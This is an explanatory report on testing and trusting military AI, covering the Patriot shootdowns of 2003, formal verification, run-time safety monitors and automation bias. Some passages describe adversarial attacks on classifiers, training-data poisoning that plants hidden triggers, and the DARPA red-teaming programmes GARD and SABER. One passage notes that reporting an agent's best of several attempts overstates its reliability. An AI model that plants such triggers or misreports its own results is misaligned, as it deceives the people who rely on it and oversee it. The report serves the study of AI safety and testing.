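Companies that make self-driving cars can collect realistic data more easily than armies can. Their cars drive on public roads every day, record situations in which the software and the driver disagree, and send the recordings back so that engineers can retrain the model. An army spends most of its time at peace, so it has few pictures of an enemy's newest vehicles, and fewer still of those vehicles damaged, burning or half hidden in a wood. Fighting provides more data, but units at the front may not have the communications to send them home. The National Academies recommend filling the gaps with synthetic data and detailed computer models of equipment, but these can leave something out, as other simulations can.

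The Patriot air defence system, which identifies and shoots down missiles and aircraft, shows how far wartime use can go beyond peacetime testing. *Developing AI Trust* reports that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's tests included a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. During the invasion, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had not included, and Patriot batteries shot down two of those aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 20,000 flights and the system misidentified 1 in 10,000 of them, or two in total. Showing that the error rate was lower than that would take almost 30,000 passes without an error. A few hundred simulated flight paths would have been too few, even if every one had been realistic.

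A failure rate is also less useful against an enemy, because it is an average over conditions that arise by chance, and an enemy can choose them. Suppose a truck fails once in 1,000 trips, always because of a certain arrangement of objects at the roadside. That may be acceptable in peacetime, but an enemy who discovers the arrangement can reproduce it on every supply road and make the truck fail every time. The risk then depends on how bad the worst case is and how hard it is for the enemy to find.

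Some of the enemy's methods are very old and require no access to the software. Camouflage, smoke and decoys change what a camera captures, and jamming cuts off signals that a system needs for navigation or communication. Other methods exploit the way neural networks learn. An attacker may make small changes to an object that mislead a classifier but not a person, or corrupt the network's training data. If the corruption plants a hidden trigger, ordinary tests will not detect it, and the National Academies consider it impossible in practice to test for every trigger.

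The 2023 study also warned against exaggerating these dangers. Much academic research assumed that the attacker had unrestricted access to the model, which is unlikely with a well-protected military system. It also measured success on standard image collections rather than in realistic operations. Ordinary hacking of the surrounding software and networks might be the larger risk. But an attack developed against a model that anyone can download sometimes works against one the attacker has never seen, so secrecy is only a partial defence.

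One common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model, add the misleading examples to its training data with the right labels, and repeat. The National Academies found that such defences were built to stop known attacks and did not work against new ones, and that models that resisted attacks better often performed worse on ordinary inputs. Nobody understood this trade-off well enough to tell a commander how much ordinary performance she would lose.

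### GARD and SABER

DARPA had set out to solve the first of these problems with its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). In announcing it, DARPA (2019) explained that existing defences protected only against specific attacks that their designers had defined in advance. It gave the example of an altered stop sign that a person would still recognise but that a network read as a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA wanted GARD to produce defences that would work against broad classes of deception.

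Much of what DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme produced was a better way to test defences. Researchers had often tested their defences against attacks they had chosen themselves, so nobody could compare the results. DARPA (2021) describes a public testbed called Armory, in which researchers can run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and see whether the result stays the same. By March 2024 the programme was near its end, and Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's central AI office. That is an advance, but even the best available defence can fall short of guaranteeing robustness.

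GARD also left open how much these attacks matter outside a laboratory. DARPA acknowledges in its description of a later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings and that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The lack of demonstrations could mean that dust, distance and movement stop the attacks from working, or equally that armed forces have not looked hard enough.

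SABER is meant to find out by building a model red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would to expose its weaknesses. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links that feed the model, and may combine several methods. The plan was to spend four months on preparation and nine months on exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles, then repeat the exercises with drones and write up the tactics that worked.

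SABER's contractors joined recently. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and in May Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. SABER's main results are therefore still to come, while the Pentagon is already setting deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

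### Agents that have to succeed every time

Language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, raise a further problem. The same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next, because the model usually chooses each fragment of text partly at random.

Suppose an agent prepares a convoy's fuel request each day and has a 0.9 probability of getting it right. If the days are independent, the probability that it gets eight requests in a row right is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The probability that it gets at least one of the eight right is almost 1. A developer who reports only the best of eight attempts could therefore make the agent look almost perfect, even though a quartermaster who needs all eight requests to be right would be let down more than half the time.

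| Chance of success per run | Eight in a row | A hundred in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. If the agent always succeeds at nine kinds of request and always fails at the tenth, its average is still 0.9, but its chance of handling a randomly chosen request correctly eight times in a row is also 0.9. An average score of 0.9 is therefore compatible with any probability from 0.43 to 0.9 of eight straight successes on the same task. Testers can tell the difference only by repeating each task. The difference matters to users, who can learn to handle the tenth kind of request themselves but cannot anticipate random failures.

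Testers also need to vary the wording of a task. Gemma 3 made a mistake in most of its attempts with one piece of code, but almost never made it after Karvonen and colleagues renamed two of the code's inputs. Running only one version, even many times, would have been misleading.

The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank in Washington, argues that language models' benchmark scores have risen without a matching improvement in their reliability in real use, and that even the best models are not safe to leave unsupervised where a failure would cause harm. Higher scores do help. An agent whose success rate rises from 0.9 to 0.99 per run more than doubles its chance of eight successes in a row, though it would still probably make a mistake somewhere in a hundred fuel requests. But one attempt per task is not enough to tell whether an agent with a higher score has also become more consistent.

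Pentagon test rules have been slow to cover these systems. The 2024 manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The 2025 guidebook covers machines that act physically, but not decision aids that only advise people. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) outlines a companion guidebook with a wider scope, but a guidebook is only advisory, whereas test agencies have to follow the procedures in a manual.

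## Can a system's behaviour be proved safe or kept within limits while it runs?

Tests only sample the situations a machine might meet. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every situation within a range an engineer defines. The engineer states a property, such as "whenever an obstacle is 10 to 50 metres ahead, the network brakes". Software then tries to prove that no input in the range breaks the property, or to find one that does, called a counterexample. Run-time assurance leaves the complicated controller unproved and adds a simpler mechanism that takes over when the machine nears a limit.

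### Two aircraft on a collision course

The classic subject for such proofs is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft computers might not have enough memory. Engineers therefore trained 45 small neural networks that did the same job in under three megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice in a situation that falls between two that testers have tried.

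Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a solver that could prove properties of these networks. One property is that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft, with both travelling at more than 960 feet per second. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second. Reluplex proved that the property holds for every input in that region, for all 42 networks on which the researchers tried it.

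Such proofs are possible because the cut-off in each unit of these networks is so simple. It replaces a negative result with zero and leaves a positive one alone. A toy network with one input *x* between 0 and 2, two units and an output *y* shows how a proof can work:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,x-1),\qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

Suppose the property is that *y* never exceeds 1. The software first works out limits for each unit separately. Since *h*₁ is at most 2 and *h*₂ is at least 0, *y* is at most 2, which is too loose a limit to prove the property. The software then splits the problem at the point where the second unit switches on. For *x* between 0 and 1, *h*₂ is zero, so *y* equals *x* and is at most 1. For *x* between 1 and 2, *y* equals *x* − (*x* − 1), which is exactly 1. Together, these two calculations prove the property for every *x* between 0 and 2.

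Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and splitting on all of them would create 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex splits on a unit only after other ways of resolving it have repeatedly failed. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough, because the tightened limits then settled the remaining units. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network. Proving one property for 41 networks took more than four and a half days, and the solver timed out on the other four.

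The counterexamples were as informative as the proofs. For one property, the solver found an input on which a network contradicted the original table, and the researchers expected retraining to correct the error. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The engineers judged this behaviour acceptable and concluded that the property was wrong.

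A proof about the advice does not guarantee that two aircraft will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how they move when they follow the advice. Katz and colleagues left the aircraft's movement for later work.

### What the tools can prove now

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The 2026 contest had 13 tools, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The table shows how the winner did on six of the contest's problem sets. "Broken" means the tool found a counterexample.

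| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Broken | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Changing between one pixel and all of them leaves the label the same | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing every pixel very slightly leaves the label the same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
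| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to pixels leave the label the same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence leaves the label the same | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Distance estimators, joined to image generators | 0.5–68 million | The estimate stays close to the true distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of about two minutes per case. The number of parameters (weights and similar settings) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winning tool proved every property tested on a classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than the on-off units of ACAS Xu. The transformers in the contest had only two or three layers, so proofs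 about the models that armed forces want for planning are a long way off.

ACT, a low-ranked tool, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. These cases are a poor test of whether a proof is right, because the people who designed the set had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers elsewhere in the contest.

Verification tools can contain bugs, so the organisers include problems whose answers they know and heavily penalise wrong answers. Vibecheck, which came second, incurred no penalties, although its makers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent. Rounding errors are harder to eliminate. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, which can change the result when an input lies very close to the edge of a property.

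Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but its accuracy may suffer. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. Brightness is measured in steps from 0 to 255. Networks trained to withstand changes of up to two steps in every pixel labelled 84 to 85 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, and software could prove that the label would stay correct under such changes for 60 to 66 percent. For networks trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps, the figures were about 57 and 35 percent. Eight steps is still a small change compared with mud on a vehicle or smoke in front of it.

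### Handing over to a trusted backup

Suppose an uncrewed truck uses a network too complicated to verify. Engineers can still limit what it does with the Simplex architecture, which has four parts. An advanced controller normally drives the truck, a trusted backup can only brake, a monitor checks how close the truck is to danger, and a switching rule decides which controller's command reaches the wheels. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a rule of this form:

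$$u=\begin{cases}u_{\text{advanced}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in the safe set}\\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *u* is the command that the truck carries out. The safe set contains only the states from which the backup can still prevent an accident. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet but is already outside the safe set.

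For the truck, the edge of the safe set is its stopping distance. If it is travelling at speed *v*, brakes at rate *a* and takes time *t* to respond, it needs

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the truck travels 10 metres before the brakes act and another 40 metres while braking, so the monitor must hand over control at least 50 metres before an obstacle. If the monitor checks only every tenth of a second, the truck can travel 2 metres between checks, so the rule needs a margin of at least 2 metres.

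| Speed | Braking | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Hand over at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 5 m/s² | 15 m | 90 m | 105 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.5 m/s² (mud) | 10 m | 80 m | 90 m |

The advanced controller does not appear in the formula, so engineers can replace it or make it more complicated without repeating the safety proof, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. This eases one of the worst problems for testers, software updates that invalidate earlier results. Hobbs and colleagues add that having a backup does not justify installing a controller in which nobody has any confidence.

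The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the monitor's model of the truck. If the monitor is set for a dry road and hands over at 50 metres, but mud has halved the braking rate, the truck will hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. The monitor could always be set for mud, but the truck would then often brake unnecessarily. It could instead calculate stopping distances for a range of possible braking rates and hand over when the lowest rate would leave no room to spare.

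A backup also needs a safe state to put the system in. A ground vehicle can stop, but an aeroplane may have to circle, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest a set of safe orbits for a spacecraft. A convoy truck that halts in front of a crater complies fully with its rule, but stopping there may be dangerous.

Limits can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it may cross the boundary while avoiding the ground. A single system that handles both dangers together can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

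### Limiting commands gradually

A controller that switches between normal driving and full braking can jolt passengers and wear out equipment. Control barrier functions express the limit in a more general form and allow gentler corrections. Engineers define a function *h*(*x*) of the machine's state *x* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For a machine whose state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, every command *u* must satisfy

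$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr)\ge -\gamma\,h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes under the command, and *γ* is a positive constant. A more general version replaces *γh* with another increasing function of *h* that is zero when *h* is zero. The condition lets *h* fall quickly far from the edge, but at the edge the right side is zero, so *h* can no longer fall and the machine cannot leave the safe set.

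Suppose the truck must stay at least 10 metres from an obstacle at distance *d*. Then *h* = *d* − 10, and since *h* falls at the truck's speed, the condition becomes *v* ≤ *γ*(*d* − 10). With *γ* at 0.25 per second, the truck may drive at up to 20 metres per second when it is 90 metres away, 10 at 50 metres and 5 at 30 metres. At 10 metres it must have stopped. A filter passes the advanced controller's command through unchanged if the command meets the condition, and otherwise replaces it with the closest command that does.

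Doubling *γ* would let the truck keep its full speed until it was 50 metres away. But the truck would then have to brake at 10 m/s², twice what it can manage. A barrier function is valid only if the machine can always carry out at least one of the commands the function allows.

Engineers disagree about whether these filters prevent chatter, the rapid switching that Simplex designs can suffer from. Hobbs and colleagues write that the filters eliminate it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter among the problems of barrier-function filters, along with the computing needed to solve an optimisation problem while the machine is moving. It recommends Simplex for vehicles that have limited computing power and must react quickly.

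### Pulling up at the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, applies the Simplex idea with a human as the advanced controller. The system works out the aircraft's position and speed. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains that it combines these with a stored map of the terrain.

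Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately, and compares that path with the ground below plus a safety margin. As long as the path stays above that margin, the pilot can keep diving. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works*, when the path touches the margin, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times gravity until it is clear. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time.

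The system waits because fighter pilots often have good reason to fly low. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers measured how much time was left at that point before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and set the threshold at about 1.5 seconds. With less time than that left, an alert pilot would already have acted. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the designers set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

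In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The instructor estimated that the student had less than four seconds to live, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

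The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. It also does nothing if it detects a failure in equipment it relies on, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. These exceptions leave gaps in its protection, but they prevent the system from causing a crash itself.

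The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) reported that the system also could not move the throttle, so it might be unable to recover the aircraft if that required reducing power. A terrain map also won't show a new radio mast until someone adds it.

### Assured Autonomy

The recovery manoeuvre in Auto GCAS is fixed, so engineers could check it thoroughly in advance. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, which describes a programme of the same name, notes that standards for safety-critical systems generally assume that a system will not learn after it enters service. The programme aimed at "continual assurance", which means updating the evidence of a learning vehicle's safety as the vehicle changes.

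One team consisted of the aircraft-equipment company Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. According to the programme's site, Assured Autonomy, the team set out to develop methods for proving properties of learning components, software that generates run-time monitors, and limits on how far a component can adapt. The team also worked on safety arguments that a computer can check. In these, each component has a contract, such as "if the camera image is clear, the distance estimate is correct to within 2 metres", and software checks that the contracts together imply that the vehicle is safe.

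The programme's main product was to be a set of free tools for commercial and military engineers, according to its tools portal, Assured Autonomy. Such tools help engineers build a safety case, but their existence is not evidence that vehicles built with them fail less often. In January 2020, well into the programme, DARPA still judged that formal safety assurances lagged behind the technology, mainly because systems relied on machine learning.

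### Guarantees that hold most of the time

Conformal prediction gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, but it works for a network of any size because it uses only a record of the network's errors. Two of the tools in the 2026 competition offered it.

Suppose the truck's monitor measures distance with a camera that sometimes makes obstacles look farther away than they are. Engineers record 99 approaches and note the camera's largest overestimate in each. If the 95th smallest of these figures is 6 metres, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the camera will overestimate by no more than 6 metres on the next approach. The truck should therefore hand over at a camera reading of 56 metres instead of 50.

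The reasoning is that the new figure is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the 95th of the old figures. In general, with *n* recorded errors and an acceptable failure rate *α*, engineers use the error in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999 recorded approaches.

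The guarantee assumes that the next approach is like another random draw from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Statisticians call such data exchangeable, because their order doesn't affect the probabilities. The assumption fails under distribution shift, or when an enemy builds an obstacle that the camera misjudges. Even when it holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all approaches, so most of the failures could occur in fog.

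### Rules that nobody can write as a formula

Proofs, monitors and conformal prediction guarantee only the property that someone has written down, and only for the kind of sensor data they assume. "Do not fly below 150 metres" is easy to write down. The function *h* is the aircraft's height, as measured by an altimeter, minus 150. The altimeter may be wrong, but engineers can measure its errors and allow for them.

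The rule "do not strike a civilian" has no such formula. To prove that a network obeys it when working from camera images, an engineer would need a mathematical definition of every arrangement of pixels that shows a civilian. Anyone who had that definition could recognise civilians without the network. Most of the image properties in the competition therefore start from a particular photograph with a known label and allow small changes to it.

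Researchers went further with the distance estimators in the competition by joining each one to a second network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance. Four more numbers control the vehicle's surroundings. Verification software could then check every distance and setting within a small range, instead of starting from one photograph. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, a limit it shares with tests in simulation.

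Engineers could instead prove a substitute property, such as that a weapon never fires when its classifier gives "civilian" a score above 0.1. Even if the proof is correct, the weapon could still destroy an armoured ambulance that its classifier mistakes for a troop carrier. Some relevant facts are also not visible in a single image. A surrendering soldier, for example, is protected from attack, but recognising surrender takes judgement about what he is doing and why.

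Supporters of technical limits can reply that a weapon can be kept away from most civilians even if it can't recognise them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires them to complete an engagement within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator. A monitor can enforce both limits with a clock and a position sensor. If there is one civilian boat per 20 square kilometres of sea, a weapon searching 400 square kilometres will have about 20 boats within reach. Confining it to 20 square kilometres reduces that to about one, and a shorter search gives other boats less time to enter the area.

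Such limits reduce harm even when the classifier is poor, which is a strong argument for them. But they do not protect the boat that remains inside the area, and an enemy who can falsify satellite navigation signals may be able to move the boundary. Limits on the type of target vary in precision. A weapon that attacks only a particular kind of radar can check a signal's frequency and timing against a list, but one that attacks only tanks has to rely on a classifier to recognise them.

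## Why do people trust a system too much or too little?

When two soldiers supervise the same machine, with the same test record and safeguards, one can accept whatever it recommends while the other checks everything or switches it off. Konaev and colleagues explain such differences with a framework from psychology that traces trust in automation to a person's disposition, the situation, and what the person has learned about the system.

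Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, before she knows anything about a particular one. It varies with age, personality and culture. In a survey of 18,000 adults that Konaev and colleagues cite, 70 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States, and younger people trusted it more than older people. If the age gap is generational, armies will become more trusting as today's recruits rise through the ranks, but if people become warier as they age, senior commanders will always tend to trust machines less than the soldiers who operate them. The national figures are less reliable, since an earlier study of attitudes towards robots found that Americans were the most positive.

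Situational trust depends on circumstances such as how hard the task is, how busy the operator is and how serious a mistake would be. A driver who trusts the uncrewed trucks behind her on an open road may not trust them in a crowded village.

Learned trust comes from using a system and from what other people have said about it. It ought to correct the other two kinds, but when failures are rare, experience is a poor guide to how reliable a system is. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every 1,000 outputs. An operator who has seen 500 outputs has a 61 percent chance of having seen no mistakes, and may conclude that the system makes none. A colleague who happens to see a mistake in the first ten outputs may conclude that the system is useless.

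### A false fire alarm

Researchers divide automation bias into omission errors, in which people miss what the machine missed, and commission errors, in which they follow the machine when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 pilots of computerised airliners in a flight simulator and found both kinds of error. The pilots missed 55 percent of the automation's failures.

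The simulator also displayed a false message that an engine was on fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), even though the researchers had reminded them before the flight of five other signs of fire they could check.

Shutting down the engine was a reasonable choice in itself, because an airliner can fly with one engine off and ignoring a real fire could kill everyone on board. But when the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" signs that had not been there, which suggests that they were not knowingly taking a precaution on weak evidence. Aviation Today offers self-doubt as another explanation. A pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that he has missed something, rather than that the computer is wrong.

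### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had participants in a simulated drone mission look briefly at images and decide whether each target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, but hadn't told them that its advice was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

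Some invented figures show why. Suppose someone is right about 70 targets in 100, and the robot disagrees with half of her right answers and half of her wrong ones. If she gives way in 60 percent of these disagreements, she abandons 21 right answers and corrects 9 wrong ones, so she ends with 58 right. She would have done better to ignore the robot, but she had no way to learn this because nobody told her which answers were right. The study's participants were civilians and the images were hard to judge, so the result may not hold for a trained analyst with a clear picture.

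People's knowledge of AI seems to affect how much they trust it, but the relationship is not linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The study compared people with different levels of knowledge, so it does not prove that a short course on AI would make soldiers overconfident in it, but it is a reason to test them for overconfidence after such a course.

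### A Tornado over Kuwait

The two aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 show how automation bias can contribute to deaths in war, and that many other causes can also be involved. Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, the screen in a Patriot battery showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight towards the battery. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The crew fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

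The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the Patriot system misclassified the aircraft. The criteria in its computer were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A reply to the encrypted challenge would have prevented the engagement. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded.

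The crew still had to decide whether to trust the system's classification of the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered threats in general, but not the specific threats from Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

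Waiting would have looked very dangerous, however, because they believed an anti-radiation missile was coming to destroy their outpost, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute to decide. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the Army for decades, says in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that they had less than ten seconds. They might have been able to ask another unit about the track in a minute, but hardly in ten seconds.

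The crew also could not easily ask their battalion headquarters, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry judged that a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

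### An order to get ready

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution contributed to the next shootdown.

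On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to their carrier. A Patriot battery reported one of them to its command centre as an incoming ballistic missile. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery or the troops it was defending. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

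There was no missile, but the operators treated the two reports as independent evidence of one. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile trajectory, or "ghost track". If that happened here, the second report added almost nothing to the first, because both came from the same interference.

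Hawley writes that the officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he either did not know or forgot in the rush that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. The interceptor looked for a ballistic missile, found the F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In Central Command's account, as The Washington Post reports it, the command centre instead ordered the launch of two missiles.

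If Hawley is right, the officer trusted the classification too much and also misunderstood what the machine would do with his order. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias. Central Command's spokeswoman eventually said that nobody would face discipline.

### Where the crews' trust came from

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and mistakes would have caused little concern. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct every step of an interception.

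Hawley argues that apparent success in that war made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but it had no effect. The Army then reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. In 2004, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq.

For 12 years, Patriot crews trained mainly for ballistic missiles, and their skill at keeping track of everything else in the air deteriorated, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills", in which crews practised set procedures instead of judging unclear cases. Personnel practices also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Hawley reports that the board concluded Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with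 such limited training.

Yet much of the crews' trust was well founded. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, successfully intercepting eight and probably the ninth. The crews' mistake was to trust it also to tell missiles from friendly aircraft, which it did much less well, so their trust lacked what Lee and See call specificity.

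The volume of coalition flights made it much harder for Patriot to avoid firing on friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged, so even rare errors mattered. The Defense Science Board judged that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust its software, suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions. Commanders also feared chemical warheads and wanted Patriot to destroy missiles at high altitude, which added to the strain.

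Ding reports that operational tests had already revealed the risk of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in training. Many exercises had also shown that the encrypted IFF performed poorly. Operators could not learn from these tests and exercises unless someone told them the results.

Hawley and Ding disagree about how much a better crew would have helped. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. Ding doubts that more experience would have reduced the risk much, because crews had too little time and information to overrule the machine. He puts more blame on a development process in which operators were consulted only when it was too late to change the design. The Tornado inquiry gives some support to both views. The weapon's crew could have waited, which would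 probably have saved the aircraft, but they had no good way of knowing that.

### When people trust too little

Allied pilots soon came to fear Patriot. The National Interest's *Fact* describes aircrews taking evasive action and making frantic radio calls when a Patriot radar locked on to them. Within days of the Tornado's loss, a US F-16 pilot responded to such a lock by firing a missile that destroyed the radar but hurt nobody.

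Commanders' trust collapsed as well. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is on its way, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. They made sense for aircraft, but they also limited Patriot's use against ballistic missiles, the one job it had done well.

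A single visible error can do lasting damage to trust even when nobody is hurt, as it did among people who watched the Army's robotic mule make a mistake. This may be partly because people expect machines to be nearly perfect. They begin with more trust than is warranted and lose it abruptly when they see the machine fail.

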